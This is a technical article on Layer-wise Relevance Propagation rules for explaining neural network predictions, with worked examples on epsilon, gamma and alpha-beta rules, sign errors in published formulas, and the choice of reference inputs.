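The epsilon rule is equivalent to Gradient × Input with each active neuron's slope of 1 replaced by a factor between 0 and 1, and the result multiplied by the output neuron's factor. The ordinary slope jumps from 0 to 1 when a neuron activates, whereas the epsilon factor rises gradually with the pre-activation and reaches one half when the pre-activation equals epsilon. A large enough epsilon should therefore make explanations smoother.

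Users' reports agree with this. Koenen and Wright say that a larger epsilon makes the results sparser and less noisy, because only the most salient relevances remain. Higgs and colleagues chose 0.1, which they call a relatively large value, to damp neurons with small pre-activations.

Epsilon is a crude filter because the factor depends only on the sum of the contributions. Contributions of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, and so do contributions of 0.05 and 0.05. The first neuron has two large effects that nearly cancel, and the second has two weak effects that agree, but both lose half their relevance at an epsilon of 0.1. Nyiri and Gibaru describe epsilon as absorbing relevance when contributions are weak or contradictory. A large epsilon may therefore remove a real balance between opposing effects along with noise.

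Nyiri and Gibaru prefer to avoid the division. They trained a network with three dense layers on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds, and found that the pixels with the most relevance under the z-rule were not very informative. They attribute this to small denominators, but two other explanations are at least as likely. The grey background is no longer zero, so it can receive relevance, and the z-rule formula they print leaves the bias out of the denominator.

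Their alternative, R-LRP, divides each contribution by the number of inputs to the neuron instead of by the pre-activation. This is close to using the epsilon rule with epsilon much larger than z_k, because the denominator is then roughly epsilon for every neuron, and dividing by it is like dividing by a constant. R-LRP has no setting to tune, but its developers say it conserves relevance only up to a multiplicative factor. For a regression output in degrees or euros, the relevance scores are therefore no longer in those units.

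### The missing sign

Many published versions of the rule use ε + z_k as the denominator, without multiplying ε by the sign of z_k. Examples appear in Higgs and colleagues, Nyiri and Gibaru, *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers* (2023), and Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, which documents a Julia package. The two versions are the same when the pre-activation z_k is positive, but when it is negative, the unsigned version moves the denominator towards zero or past it.

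Take an output neuron and an epsilon of 0.1. The table shows the factor by which each version multiplies the relevance that the z-rule would give:

| Output | Factor with the sign | Factor without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| −0.05 | 0.33 | −1 |
| −0.09 | 0.47 | −9 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | Division by zero |
| −0.11 | 0.52 | 11 |
| −1 | 0.91 | 1.11 |

When the output is between −0.1 and 0, the unsigned version reverses the sign of every relevance. If the output is −0.05, for example, a feature that lowered it by 0.3 appears to have raised it by 0.3. When the output is just below −0.1, the signs are right but the relevances are far too large, and they are still somewhat too large for more negative outputs.

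The error persists in publications because it rarely matters in the networks LRP was developed for. Inactive ReLU neurons have no relevance to pass on, so in hidden layers the unsigned version fails only if a pre-activation is exactly −ε. At the output of a classifier, users mostly explain the winning class, whose logit is usually positive. However, a regression network whose targets are standardised to a mean of 0 gives negative outputs about half the time.

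Hidden layers can also cause trouble if their negative values carry relevance. This happens with tanh neurons, and in residual networks, where a layer's output is added to an earlier one before the ReLU. In *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, a discussion on Zennit's GitHub page, a user reported residual network heatmaps with nearly all the relevance in a few spots. The user traced the problem to the denominators and compared several ways of stabilising them on a few test values, the first of which was exactly −ε.

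The code may be correct even if the formula is missing a sign. Higgs and colleagues used standardised data and an epsilon of 0.1 in every layer, the conditions in which the error would do the most damage. But their results had a correlation of 0.95 with Gradient × Input, and a few hugely inflated explanations would probably have made it much lower. Anyone using an unfamiliar implementation can test it with a single linear neuron whose output is slightly above −ε. The relevances should have the same signs as the contributions.

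### Predictions near zero

The correct, signed rule also has a problem with continuous outputs, because it can give the same contribution very different relevances in different predictions. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2.98, giving an output of 0.02. The z-rule returns these contributions unchanged. An epsilon of 0.1 at the output multiplies them by 0.02 / 0.12, or one sixth, which gives relevances of 0.5 and −0.497. If the contributions in another prediction are 3 and −1, the output is 2 and the relevances are 2.86 and −0.95. The first feature's relevance is almost six times as large in the second prediction, although it contributed 3 in both.

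With standardised targets, the average outcome is zero, so predictions near zero are common. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 8% are within 0.1 of zero, and an epsilon of 0.1 at the output removes at least half their relevance. About 31% are within 0.4 of zero and lose at least a fifth. Relevance averaged over a dataset will then understate the inputs that matter in ordinary conditions relative to those that matter in extreme ones.

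When the output is exactly zero, every relevance is also zero. For example, contributions of 3 and −3 both get a relevance of zero, even though the forecast may be average because these two strong effects offset each other.

The size of the effect also depends on the unit of the output. If a network predicts a flat's price as 150 thousand euros, an epsilon of 0.1 at the output removes less than a tenth of a percent of the relevance. If the same network gives the same price as 0.15 million euros, that epsilon removes 40%.

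This damping has no benefit, because everything in the explanation passes through the one output neuron, so its factor scales all features equally and can't separate signal from noise. The simplest remedy is to use no epsilon at the output layer. For a linear output neuron, the relevance equals the pre-activation, so the two cancel and the message is the contribution, a_j w_jk. Computing this product directly avoids the division and gives the right answer even when the output is zero.

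Some software doesn't allow this. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the library DeepExplain has only the epsilon rule for LRP and can't assign different rules to different layers. But since the output factor is the same for all features, a user can undo it afterwards by multiplying every relevance by (|f| + ε) / |f|, where f is the output. In the example, this multiplier is 6, which turns 0.5 back into 3. The correction works for any nonzero output.

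Starting the backward pass from 1 instead of the output value, as the electrophysiology study did for its classifier, can cause a related problem. For the output of 0.02, the z-rule then returns relevance scores of 150 and −149. An epsilon of 0.1 reduces them to 25 and −24.8, which makes the problem harder to notice but does not fix it.

### Setting epsilon and reporting the loss

Published values of epsilon differ by many orders of magnitude:

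| Source | Epsilon | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Zennit, default | 0.000001 | Yes |
| tdhook, default | 0.000001 | Yes |
| Julia-XAI, default | 0.000001 | Not in the documented formula |
| Higgs and colleagues | 0.1 in every layer | Not in the printed formula |
| Tutorial code quoted in Zennit's discussion | 0.25 times the layer's typical pre-activation | No |

*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) uses an even smaller value, 10⁻¹⁶, when explaining predictions of how well molecules dissolve in water. In the single-precision arithmetic common in deep learning, adding 10⁻¹⁶ to any number above a few billionths leaves the number unchanged, so it prevents only division by zero. What the paper calls the epsilon-stabilised rule also keeps only the positive contributions. This makes it the alpha-1-beta-0 rule with a safeguard, so the paper's results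 are not evidence about the epsilon rule as defined here.

The tutorial code sets epsilon to 0.25 times the root mean square of the layer's pre-activations (the square root of the average of their squares). If the root mean square is 10, epsilon is 2.5.

Scaling epsilon in this way makes sense when the rule is used as a filter. A fixed 0.1 would suppress nearly all the relevance in a layer with pre-activations around 0.01 and have almost no effect in a layer where they are around 100. With the scaled version, a neuron of typical size passes on 80% of its relevance in any layer, and a neuron a tenth of that size passes on 29%. But even typical neurons lose a fifth of their relevance, so about 11% is left after ten such layers. This loss hardly matters for a heatmap whose colours are rescaled, but it matters for relevances in degrees or euros.

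Zennit's *core.py* contains this scaling as an option, with the sign that the tutorial code lacks. A second option, clipping, raises any denominator smaller than epsilon to epsilon and leaves larger ones alone. A neuron then passes on everything if its pre-activation is at least epsilon, and |z_k| / ε of its relevance otherwise. The table compares the settings on the two-input network:

| Setting | Relevance of x_1 | Relevance of x_2 | Sum |
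|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule, or epsilon of 0.000001 | 5.00 | −4.00 | 1.00 |
| Clipping at 0.1 in both layers | 5.00 | −4.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 in the hidden layer only | 4.50 | −3.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 in both layers | 4.09 | −3.35 | 0.75 |
| Scaled by 0.25, hidden layer only | 3.47 | −2.99 | 0.48 |
| 1 in both layers | 1.17 | −1.08 | 0.08 |

For a continuous output, it is sensible to start with a tiny epsilon in the hidden layers and none at the output. If the result is too noisy, one can then try a scaled or clipped epsilon, and it is worth checking whether the main conclusions hold when that epsilon is halved and doubled. If a much larger epsilon seems necessary just to keep the numbers finite, something else is probably wrong. In the Zennit discussion, the library's developer noted that VGG, a family of image classifiers, needed a larger epsilon when the bias was left out, which is the case of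 the faulty denominator described in the previous section.

Rescaling the relevances until they add up to the output is an unreliable way to repair the sum. With an epsilon of 0.1 in both layers, it turns 4.09 and −3.35 into 5.47 and −4.47, which are both larger in magnitude than under the z-rule. The sum is a small difference between large numbers, so dividing by it magnifies any error, and if the sum has the wrong sign, rescaling flips the sign of every relevance.

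A better solution is to report how much relevance epsilon absorbs. Each neuron loses ε / (|z_k| + ε) times its relevance. The software can add up these losses during the backward pass, separately from the biases' share. If the first hidden neuron has a bias of 1, as in the earlier variant of the example, the output is 4. With an epsilon of 0.1 in both layers, the features receive 4.65 and −3.72, the bias receives 2.79, and epsilon absorbs 0.28. Without this breakdown, a reader would see that the features add up to 0.93 instead of 4 and might blame epsilon for a gap that is mostly due to the bias.

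## Favouring positive contributions with the gamma rule

The epsilon rule damps neurons whose contributions nearly cancel, and the relevance it takes from them is lost. The gamma rule damps the same neurons but adds that relevance to their positive contributions, so the total stays the same. Montavon and colleagues introduced it in 2019. It replaces every weight w_jk with w_jk + γ · max(w_jk, 0), both above and below the line:

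R_j = Σ_k [ a_j (w_jk + γ max(w_jk, 0)) / Σ_l a_l (w_lk + γ max(w_lk, 0)) ] · R_k

Gamma (γ) is a constant of zero or more that the user chooses. If it is 0.25, a weight of 2 becomes 2.5 and a weight of −2 stays the same. Julia-XAI's formula treats biases the same way, multiplying a positive bias by 1 + γ before it enters the denominator. A tutorial from TU Berlin computes the new weights in one line of code. Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* combines the z, epsilon and gamma rules into a single formula, with one setting for epsilon and one for the function that modifies the weights.

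When gamma is 0, the weights don't change and the gamma rule is the same as the z-rule. Without biases, the gamma rule conserves relevance for any gamma, by the same proof as for the z-rule. That proof doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so it also works for any other modification of them, as long as the denominator isn't zero.

In a network with biases, the relevances sum exactly to the output only if the biases' shares are included, as under the z-rule. But gamma changes the size of those shares. In the variant of the two-input network with a bias of 1 and an output of 4, the z-rule assigns 5 and −4 to the inputs and 3 to the bias. With a gamma of 0.25 in both layers, the inputs get 4.23 and −2.71, and the bias gets 2.48.

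### The two-input network at different gammas

In the version without biases, the output neuron has contributions of 3 and −2. A gamma of 0.25 raises the 3 to 3.75, so the denominator is 1.75 and the hidden neurons receive 2.14 and −1.14 instead of 3 and −2. The first hidden neuron's contributions of 2 and −1 become 2.5 and −1, so it sends 3.57 to x_1 and −1.43 to x_2. The second hidden neuron has two equal positive contributions, which gamma raises by the same factor, so it still sends half its relevance, −0.57, to each input. The totals for x_1 and x_2 are 3 and −2.

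| Gamma in both layers | Relevance of x_1 | Relevance of x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (z-rule) | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.88 | −2.88 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.08 | −0.08 | 1 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row sums to 1, so conservation is no basis for choosing between them. They can instead be compared with the Shapley values, which depend on how the user defines an absent feature. If absent features are set to zero, the network outputs 0 with no features, 5 with x_1 alone, −1 with x_2 alone and 1 with both. The Shapley values are then 3.5 and −2.5, which lie between the rows for gamma values of 0.1 and 0.25. By comparison, the z-rule exaggerates both effects, and an infinite gamma removes one of them. A single invented network can't establish which gamma is best for other networks, but it does show that moving away from the z-rule can bring the relevances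 closer to the Shapley values.

The gamma rule favours contributions that raise a neuron's own pre-activation, whether that neuron raises or lowers the output. The second hidden neuron, for example, lowers the output, so its relevance is negative. Both inputs activate it, so both get negative messages from it.

### The alpha-beta rule and the infinite limit

As γ grows, the gamma rule approaches a rule that uses only positive weights. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by γ turns each modified weight into w_jk / γ + max(w_jk, 0), and the first term vanishes in the limit. Each input j then receives relevance in proportion to a_j · max(w_jk, 0). If all activations are non-negative, these products are exactly the positive contributions.

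This limit is one setting of Bach and colleagues' alpha-beta rule. The full formula is

R_j = Σ_k [ α · (a_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ_l (a_l w_lk)⁺ − β · (a_j w_jk)⁻ / Σ_l (a_l w_lk)⁻ ] · R_k, with α − β = 1

The raised plus keeps a positive number and sets a negative one to zero, and the raised minus does the opposite. With α = 1 and β = 0, the second term disappears, leaving the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which some software calls z-plus. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) lists as a known result that the gamma rule converges to this rule. The exception is a neuron with no positive contributions. Gamma then has nothing to increase, so the gamma rule equals the z-rule at every gamma, while the alpha-1-beta-0 formula gives 0/0. The proofs in the paper's supplement (2026) treat this case separately.

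Notation for alpha and beta varies between sources, as does the handling of the bias. Nyiri and Gibaru require α + β = 1 and add the second term, so their β = −1 corresponds to β = 1 in the formula above. Binder and colleagues write 1 + β in place of α. Samek and colleagues treat the bias as one more input, whereas Julia-XAI's printed formula includes it in every term of the sum, which, read literally, counts it once per input.

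Julia-XAI's default of α = 2 and β = 1 doesn't always conserve relevance. In the two-input network, the hidden neurons receive 2 and −1. The first sends 4 and −2 to the inputs. The second has only positive contributions, so no input receives the β share. It sends −1 to each input, a total of −2, twice what it received. The inputs therefore get 3 and −3, which add up to 0 instead of 1. Binder and colleagues' proof that the shares add up to 1 + β − β = 1 holds only if a neuron has contributions of both signs. Software can avoid the problem by using α = 1 and β = 0 for neurons whose contributions are all positive, which gives 3.5 and −2.5 here.

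Unlike in the alpha-beta rule, the share of relevance that negative contributions receive in the gamma rule depends on their size. With α = 2 and β = 1, the alpha-beta rule gives the negative contributions together the same share whether they total −2 or −0.002, while the gamma rule gives a tiny negative contribution a tiny share.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) derives a version of the alpha-beta rule for attention layers, in which each token takes a weighted average of values computed from other tokens. This version multiplies each contribution to a value by the attention weight, then separates the positive products from the negative ones.

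### Why the maps become smoother

Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions, and N the total size of its negative ones, counting the bias on whichever side it falls. The pre-activation is z = P − N. Under the gamma rule, the denominator is

(1 + γ)P − N = z + γP

The gamma rule has the same denominator, z + γP, as the epsilon rule with epsilon equal to γP, where P is the sum of the positive contributions. Compared with the z-rule, the messages for negative contributions shrink by the factor z / (z + γP), as they would under that epsilon rule. The messages for positive contributions have the same factor times 1 + γ, which restores exactly the relevance that epsilon would have absorbed.

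Because this built-in epsilon depends on P, the gamma rule can distinguish neurons whose contributions nearly cancel from neurons whose contributions are merely small, which a fixed epsilon can't. In the previous section, an epsilon of 0.1 absorbed half the relevance of two neurons, one with contributions of 5 and −4.9 and the other with 0.05 and 0.05. A gamma of 0.25 reduces the first neuron's negative message to 7% of its z-rule size and its positive message to 9%, but leaves the second neuron's messages unchanged.

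For an active ReLU neuron, P is larger than N, which limits how far the opposing shares can grow:

- The positive contributions together receive less than 1 + 1/γ times the neuron's relevance.
- The negative contributions together receive less than 1/γ times it, with the opposite sign.

When a neuron's contributions have a positive sum, a gamma of 0.25 limits its positive messages to a total of 5 times its relevance and its negative messages to 4 times. At a gamma of 1 these limits fall to 2 and 1, while the z-rule has no limit. The difference builds up over several layers. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and contributions of 3 and −2, the absolute values of its messages add up to 5 under the z-rule, 3.29 at a gamma of 0.25, and 2 at a gamma of 1. If this happened in three successive layers and no messages cancelled, the totals would be 125, about 35, and 8.

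The gamma rule also reduces the effect of neurons switching on and off, which makes gradients noisy. The earlier hidden neuron, with contributions of 1 and −0.99, sends messages of 3 and −2.97 under the z-rule. If the second contribution were −1.01, the neuron would be inactive and send nothing, so a 2% change in one contribution can create or remove two large, opposite messages. With a gamma of 0.25 in the hidden layer, the messages are only 0.14 and −0.11, and they shrink to zero as the neuron approaches its threshold.

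Samek and colleagues justify favouring positive contributions on practical grounds. It is hard to tell whether an individual pixel helped or hindered in stacked convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image, so they prefer to assign relevance to groups of pixels. This is reasonable for a heatmap, but like a large epsilon, it can also suppress a real balance between opposing effects.

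Binder and colleagues prove the limit on growth for whole networks. If the backward pass starts from 1, all relevances under alpha-1-beta-0 lie between 0 and 1, whatever the weights, whereas their bound for a gradient grows with the weights. A user who averages explanations over many altered copies of an input needs fewer copies when the range is narrower. Binder and colleagues prove a similar bound for the gamma rule, but only if gamma is above 1 and N is less than √γ times P at every neuron that has positive contributions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover common settings such as 0.25, which Zimmermann and Loho (2026) use for their comparisons in *Hidden Monotonicity*.

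### How a negative output reverses the signs

All of this relied on P being larger than N. At a linear output neuron with a negative value, N is larger. Suppose the contributions are 2 and −3, so the output is −1. The z-rule returns the contributions unchanged, and the gamma rule gives:

| Gamma | Modified contributions | Denominator | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and −3 | −1 | 2 and −3 |
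| 0.25 | 2.5 and −3 | −0.5 | 5 and −6 |
| 0.5 | 3 and −3 | 0 | Division by zero |
| 1 | 4 and −3 | 1 | −4 and 3 |
| Infinite | Only the positive one counts | – | −1 and 0 |

With γ = 0.25, the rule inflates the opposing effects it is supposed to restrain. With γ = 1, it reverses both signs, so the neuron that raised the output appears to have lowered it. The relevances still add up to −1, so a conservation check would not reveal the problem.

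The denominator (1 + γ)P − N is zero when γ = N/P − 1, which is 0.5 in the example. Below this value the relevances are too large, and above it their signs are reversed. The signs therefore reverse whenever N exceeds P by less than the fraction γ. With a gamma of 0.25, contributions of 10 and −11 get relevances of −8.33 and 7.33, while contributions of 10 and −12.6, just outside this range, get 325 and −327.6. Reversal affects outputs that are negative but small relative to the contributions. As with the epsilon rule's missing sign, this rarely matters for a classifier's winning class but often does in regression with standardised targets.

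A stabiliser doesn't solve this. Zimmermann and Loho add a small epsilon with the same sign as the modified denominator, which prevents division by zero but preserves a reversed sign. With a denominator of exactly zero, an epsilon of one millionth and software that treats the sign of zero as positive, the relevances in the example are −3 million and 3 million. Binder and colleagues' condition on gamma keeps the denominator away from zero, but it doesn't restore the signs either. In the example, it requires a gamma above 2.25, and a gamma of 3 gives relevances of −1.6 and 0.6.

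The error spreads to the inputs. The two-input network produces these contributions when its output weights are 2 and −1.5. The z-rule then assigns the inputs 2.5 and −3.5, while a gamma of 1 in both layers assigns them −3.83 and 2.83. If only the hidden layer uses a gamma of 1 and the output layer uses the z-rule, the inputs get 1.17 and −2.17, which have the right signs.

This last combination works because the gamma rule is safe in the hidden layer. An active ReLU neuron has a positive pre-activation, so if it receives non-negative activations, gamma can only increase the denominator, and every message keeps the sign it would have had under the z-rule for the same R_k. Inactive neurons have no relevance to pass on. A hidden layer receives non-negative activations from a ReLU layer below it, but the first hidden layer receives the features themselves, which can be negative.

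### Negative inputs

The gamma rule increases positive weights, and a positive weight makes a negative contribution when the input is negative. Consider an active ReLU neuron with inputs of −2 and −1 and weights of −1 and 1.5. The contributions are 2 and −1.5, and the pre-activation is 0.5. Gamma increases only the weight of 1.5, which belongs to the negative contribution. Let the neuron's relevance also be 0.5:

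| Gamma | Modified contributions | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and −1.5 | 2 and −1.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 and −1.875 | 8 and −7.5 |
| 0.33… (one third) | 2 and −2 | Division by zero |
| 1 | 2 and −3 | −1 and 1.5 |

The rule now favours the opposing contribution and fails as it does at a negative output, even though the neuron is an ordinary active ReLU. With two positive weights and inputs of 2 and −1, gamma would have no effect because it would multiply both contributions by the same factor.

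Samek and colleagues state that the gamma and alpha-beta rules assume positive inputs, and recommend special rules for a first layer that can receive negative ones. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) mentions the same restriction. This restriction is easy to overlook in regression, where standardised features are negative about half the time. For example, in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) generated a regression dataset whose 458 inputs are sea surface temperature anomalies (deviations from the seasonal norm) drawn from a distribution centred on zero.

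Some definitions, such as that of Binder and colleagues, avoid this part of the problem by increasing positive contributions instead of positive weights. In the example, with a gamma of 0.25, their version gives the intended messages of 1.25 and −0.75. The two versions agree for non-negative activations and both are called LRP-gamma, so a user with negative inputs should check which one the software uses, which can be done by testing a single neuron like this one. Increasing positive contributions doesn't help with a negative output, however, because the example with a negative output had no negative activations.

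Even the version based on contributions may need a very large gamma in networks whose hidden values have both signs. SwinV2-Tiny is an image classifier of this kind, and in the 2026 supplement a gamma of 10 is too low for it while 1,000 is appropriate. At 1,000, the opposing contributions usually have little influence.

### The generalised gamma rule

*Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) extended the rule to networks with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The published formula has separate terms for positive and negative activations and for positive and negative pre-activations. In terms of contributions, it simplifies to one instruction: multiply a contribution by 1 + γ if it has the same sign as the neuron's pre-activation, and leave it alone otherwise. Writing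 c_jk for the contribution a_j w_jk and c′_jk for the modified contribution,

R_j = Σ_k (c′_jk / Σ_l c′_lk) · R_k

The bias enters the denominator in the same way. The denominator is z_k plus γ times the sum of the contributions that have the same sign as z_k. It therefore has the same sign as z_k and is at least as large in magnitude, so it can be zero only if z_k is zero, and no message changes sign.

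In the failing case, the output is −1, so the contribution of −3 now gets the increase. At a gamma of 0.25 it becomes −3.75, and the denominator is −1.75. The relevances are

- (2 / −1.75) · (−1) = 1.14
- (−3.75 / −1.75) · (−1) = −2.14

These messages have the right signs and add up to −1. A gamma of 0.5, which made the plain rule divide by zero, gives messages of 0.8 and −1.8. A gamma of 1 gives 0.5 and −1.5, and as gamma grows further, the messages approach 0 and −1. The neuron with negative inputs has a positive pre-activation, so at a gamma of 0.25 it gets messages of 1.25 and −0.75, the same as when only positive contributions increase.

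The generalised rule also treats a quantity and its negative alike. If the output weights of a network that predicts temperature change are negated so that it predicts cooling instead, every relevance changes sign and keeps its size. The plain rule lacks this symmetry. With a gamma of 0.25, it assigns relevances of 2.14 and −1.14 to contributions of 3 and −2, but −6 and 5 to contributions of −3 and 2. Which direction counts as positive is often arbitrary in regression, so an explanation shouldn't depend on that choice.

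With ordinary ReLU and non-negative inputs, the generalised rule gives the same messages as the plain rule in hidden layers. In a leaky ReLU network, a gamma of 0 makes the generalised rule equivalent to Gradient × Input. The 2021 paper used a gamma of 0.25 in layers 1 to 17 and 0 in layers 18 to 35, so the upper half of its network used the z-rule. Julia-XAI includes the generalised rule, also with a default gamma of 0.25.

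However, the generalised rule does not preserve the sizes of contributions to an output near zero. In the previous section's example, contributions of 3 and −2.98 gave an output of 0.02. With a gamma of 0.25 at the output neuron, their relevances are only 0.097 and −0.077. If the contributions are 3 and −1, the relevances are 2.73 and −0.73. The contribution of 3 therefore receives 28 times as much relevance in the second prediction as in the first. With an epsilon of 0.1, it receives almost six times as much. Using the z-rule at the output neuron instead avoids the problem in both cases.

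### Why alpha-1-beta-0 gives every input the sign of the output

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule can't show that some features raised a prediction and others lowered it. The proof starts at the top layer, where only the output neuron has relevance, and that relevance is the output f. Suppose that in some layer no neuron has relevance of the opposite sign to f. The rule gives neuron j in the layer below

R_j = Σ_k [ (a_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ_l (a_l w_lk)⁺ ] · R_k

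Every fraction is zero or positive, so R_j is a sum of terms that are zero or have the sign of f. Repeating this step gives the same result for every layer down to the features, so no feature can have relevance of the opposite sign to f. Samek and colleagues describe the relevances from this rule as positive, which is correct when the output f is positive.

The proof doesn't depend on the signs of the activations or on how the network was trained. It also covers the generalised gamma rule with an infinite gamma, because only contributions that have the same sign as the pre-activation then receive a share of the relevance, and those shares can't be negative either.

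The flat from the introduction shows what information alpha-1-beta-0 loses. Its price of 150 thousand euros was made up of 180 for floor area, −80 for distance from the centre and 50 for the bias. Alpha-1-beta-0 assigns 117 to floor area, 0 to distance and 33 to the bias. The second flat was the same size but closer to the centre, and cost 220 thousand. For this flat, the rule assigns 172 to floor area, 0 to distance and 48 to the bias. Distance explains the whole difference in price, but the rule gives it zero relevance both times and attributes the difference to floor area and the bias.

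A negative output can produce an even worse explanation. In the introduction's temperature forecast of 2 degrees below average, cloud cover contributed −3 and wind direction +1. If these are contributions to a single linear output, alpha-1-beta-0 assigns the whole −2 to wind direction, the only input that made the forecast warmer, and nothing to cloud cover. As gamma goes to infinity, the generalised gamma rule assigns the whole −2 to cloud cover, which is more sensible but still omits the wind's opposing effect.

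Zimmermann and Loho try to keep opposing evidence while working only with non-negative weights. They split a ReLU network into two streams whose difference is the original output, send relevance back through both, and subtract one map from the other. They set gamma to 0 because it would multiply every contribution by the same factor and so make no difference. But the backward pass starts from the positive stream's output, and the relevances of the two streams add up to that value instead of the prediction. The final map can therefore contain both positive and negative values, but they don't divide a predicted price or temperature among the inputs.

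The proof does not apply to a finite gamma, because the fractions can then be negative. How negative they are depends on the size of gamma. When a neuron has contributions of 3 and −2, the negative one receives −114% of the neuron's relevance at a gamma of 0.25, −50% at 1, and −0.07% at 1,000. An experiment with alpha-1-beta-0 is therefore good evidence about a gamma of 1,000 in such neurons, but weak evidence about a gamma of 0.25.

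## Deciding what the explanation is measured against

Every rule divides up the number that the backward pass starts from, so the user has to choose that number first. The user also has to know which alternative the explanation compares the prediction with, because LRP uses a default one.

### The start value

For a classifier, relevance propagation usually starts from a single logit. This can mislead when two classes share evidence, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

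Suppose fur contributes 4 and ear shape contributes 1 to a cat logit of 5, while fur contributes 4 and ear shape −1 to a dog logit of 3. An explanation of the cat logit gives most of the relevance to fur, which doesn't help separate cats from dogs. To explain the difference of 2 between the logits, the user starts with a relevance of 5 at the cat neuron and −3 at the dog neuron. With the z-rule in the output layer, fur gets 0 and ear shape gets 2. With a gamma of 0.25 in that layer, fur gets 0.25 and ear shape gets 1.75, so fur has some relevance that it shouldn't have.

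Mamalakis and colleagues recommend explaining the rejected classes as well as the winning one. This needs care with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, because a rejected class often has a negative logit and the rule gives every feature's relevance the same sign as the value it starts from. In one of their examples, features that supported the rejected class received negative relevance, as did those that opposed it.

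For a regression model, the start value should be the prediction in its original unit. Letzgus and colleagues advise users who train on standardised targets to convert the model back afterwards. Suppose the flat prices in the training data have a mean of 200 thousand euros and a standard deviation of 50 thousand, so that an output of −1 means a predicted price of 150 thousand. The conversion multiplies the output weights and bias by 50, then adds 200 to the bias. With the z-rule in the output layer, the features' relevances become 50 times as large, which puts them in thousands of euros, and the added 200 goes to the bias.

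A nonlinear transformation can't be undone in this way. If a network predicts the logarithm of a flat's price, a relevance of 0.1 corresponds to multiplying the price by about 1.105, so the amount in euros depends on the price of the flat. Letzgus and colleagues discourage such transformations when the unit matters.

### What zero stands for

Comparing a two-class score with zero explains why the model chose one class over the other, but a price of zero marks no such boundary. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show that the problem exists even in a linear model. Multiplying each weight by its feature value looks like the only sensible attribution, but it assumes a reference input in which every feature is zero. For a general reference input x̂, the attribution is

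R_i = w_i (x_i − x̂_i)

The first flat from the introduction has 60 square metres, is 4 kilometres from the centre and costs 150 thousand euros. Its attributions depend heavily on the reference:

| Reference input | Price of the reference | Floor area | Distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features zero | 50 | +180 | −80 | +100 |
| An average flat, 70 m² and 3 km | 200 | −30 | −20 | −50 |
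| The second flat, 60 m² and 0.5 km | 220 | 0 | −70 | −70 |

A flat's floor area can correctly be described as raising the price by 180 thousand euros compared with a flat of no size, or as lowering it by 30 thousand compared with an average flat.

The same study shows the effect in a neural network. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff trained a small ReLU network on climate simulations to estimate the global mean temperature of a year, without that year's natural fluctuations, from a map of 10,512 surface temperatures. For the simulated year 2022 it estimated 15.4°C. They explained this estimate against four references:

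| Reference map | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Regions with the most attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Mid-latitude land and oceans, including the Himalayas |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas and eastern Asia |

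The Himalayas matter a lot for explaining the warming since the nineteenth century but hardly at all for explaining the difference from 0°C. A climate scientist is unlikely to care about the difference from 0°C, which mostly reflects the heat stored in the tropics.

These maps come from Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the reference to the input, and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. Both let the user set the reference, and they gave almost identical maps when they used the same one. LRP and Gradient × Input use a zero reference unless the user modifies them. LRP maps can therefore differ greatly from those of a method that uses an average input as its reference, for reasons unrelated to the quality of either method.

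Standardising the inputs changes LRP's reference. A standardised feature is zero when the original feature equals its mean, so the explanation describes departures from the average input. Higgs and colleagues point out that their Lorenz-63 system never visits the state where all raw coordinates are zero. Standardisation replaces that reference with the mean state, which is usually easier to interpret but may not be a possible state either.

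Standardising the targets is separate from standardising the inputs, and makes an output of zero represent the average outcome. A nonlinear network doesn't necessarily predict the average outcome for the average input, so a user who standardises both can't assume that an input of zero will produce an output of zero.

### Shifting the inputs

Mamalakis and colleagues tested how much the zero reference matters in a convolutional network that classifies images of frames. Frame pixels were 1 and all others 0. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases of the first layer to compensate:

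b_k* = b_k + Σ_j w_jk

The new network gave exactly the same predictions for the shifted images as the old one gave for the originals, but most LRP maps changed completely. The frames, which were now zero, got no relevance, and the maps mostly highlighted their outlines.

For example, if a neuron has an input of 1, a weight of 2 and no bias, the input contributes 2. After the shift, the input is 0 and the bias is 2. The pre-activation is still 2, but all of it now comes from the bias. Any rule based on activation times weight gives an input of zero no relevance, a property that Mamalakis and colleagues call "ignorant to zero input". They give the example of a function that sums the cosines of its inputs. When all inputs are zero, each one adds 1 to the output, but these methods attribute zero to each.

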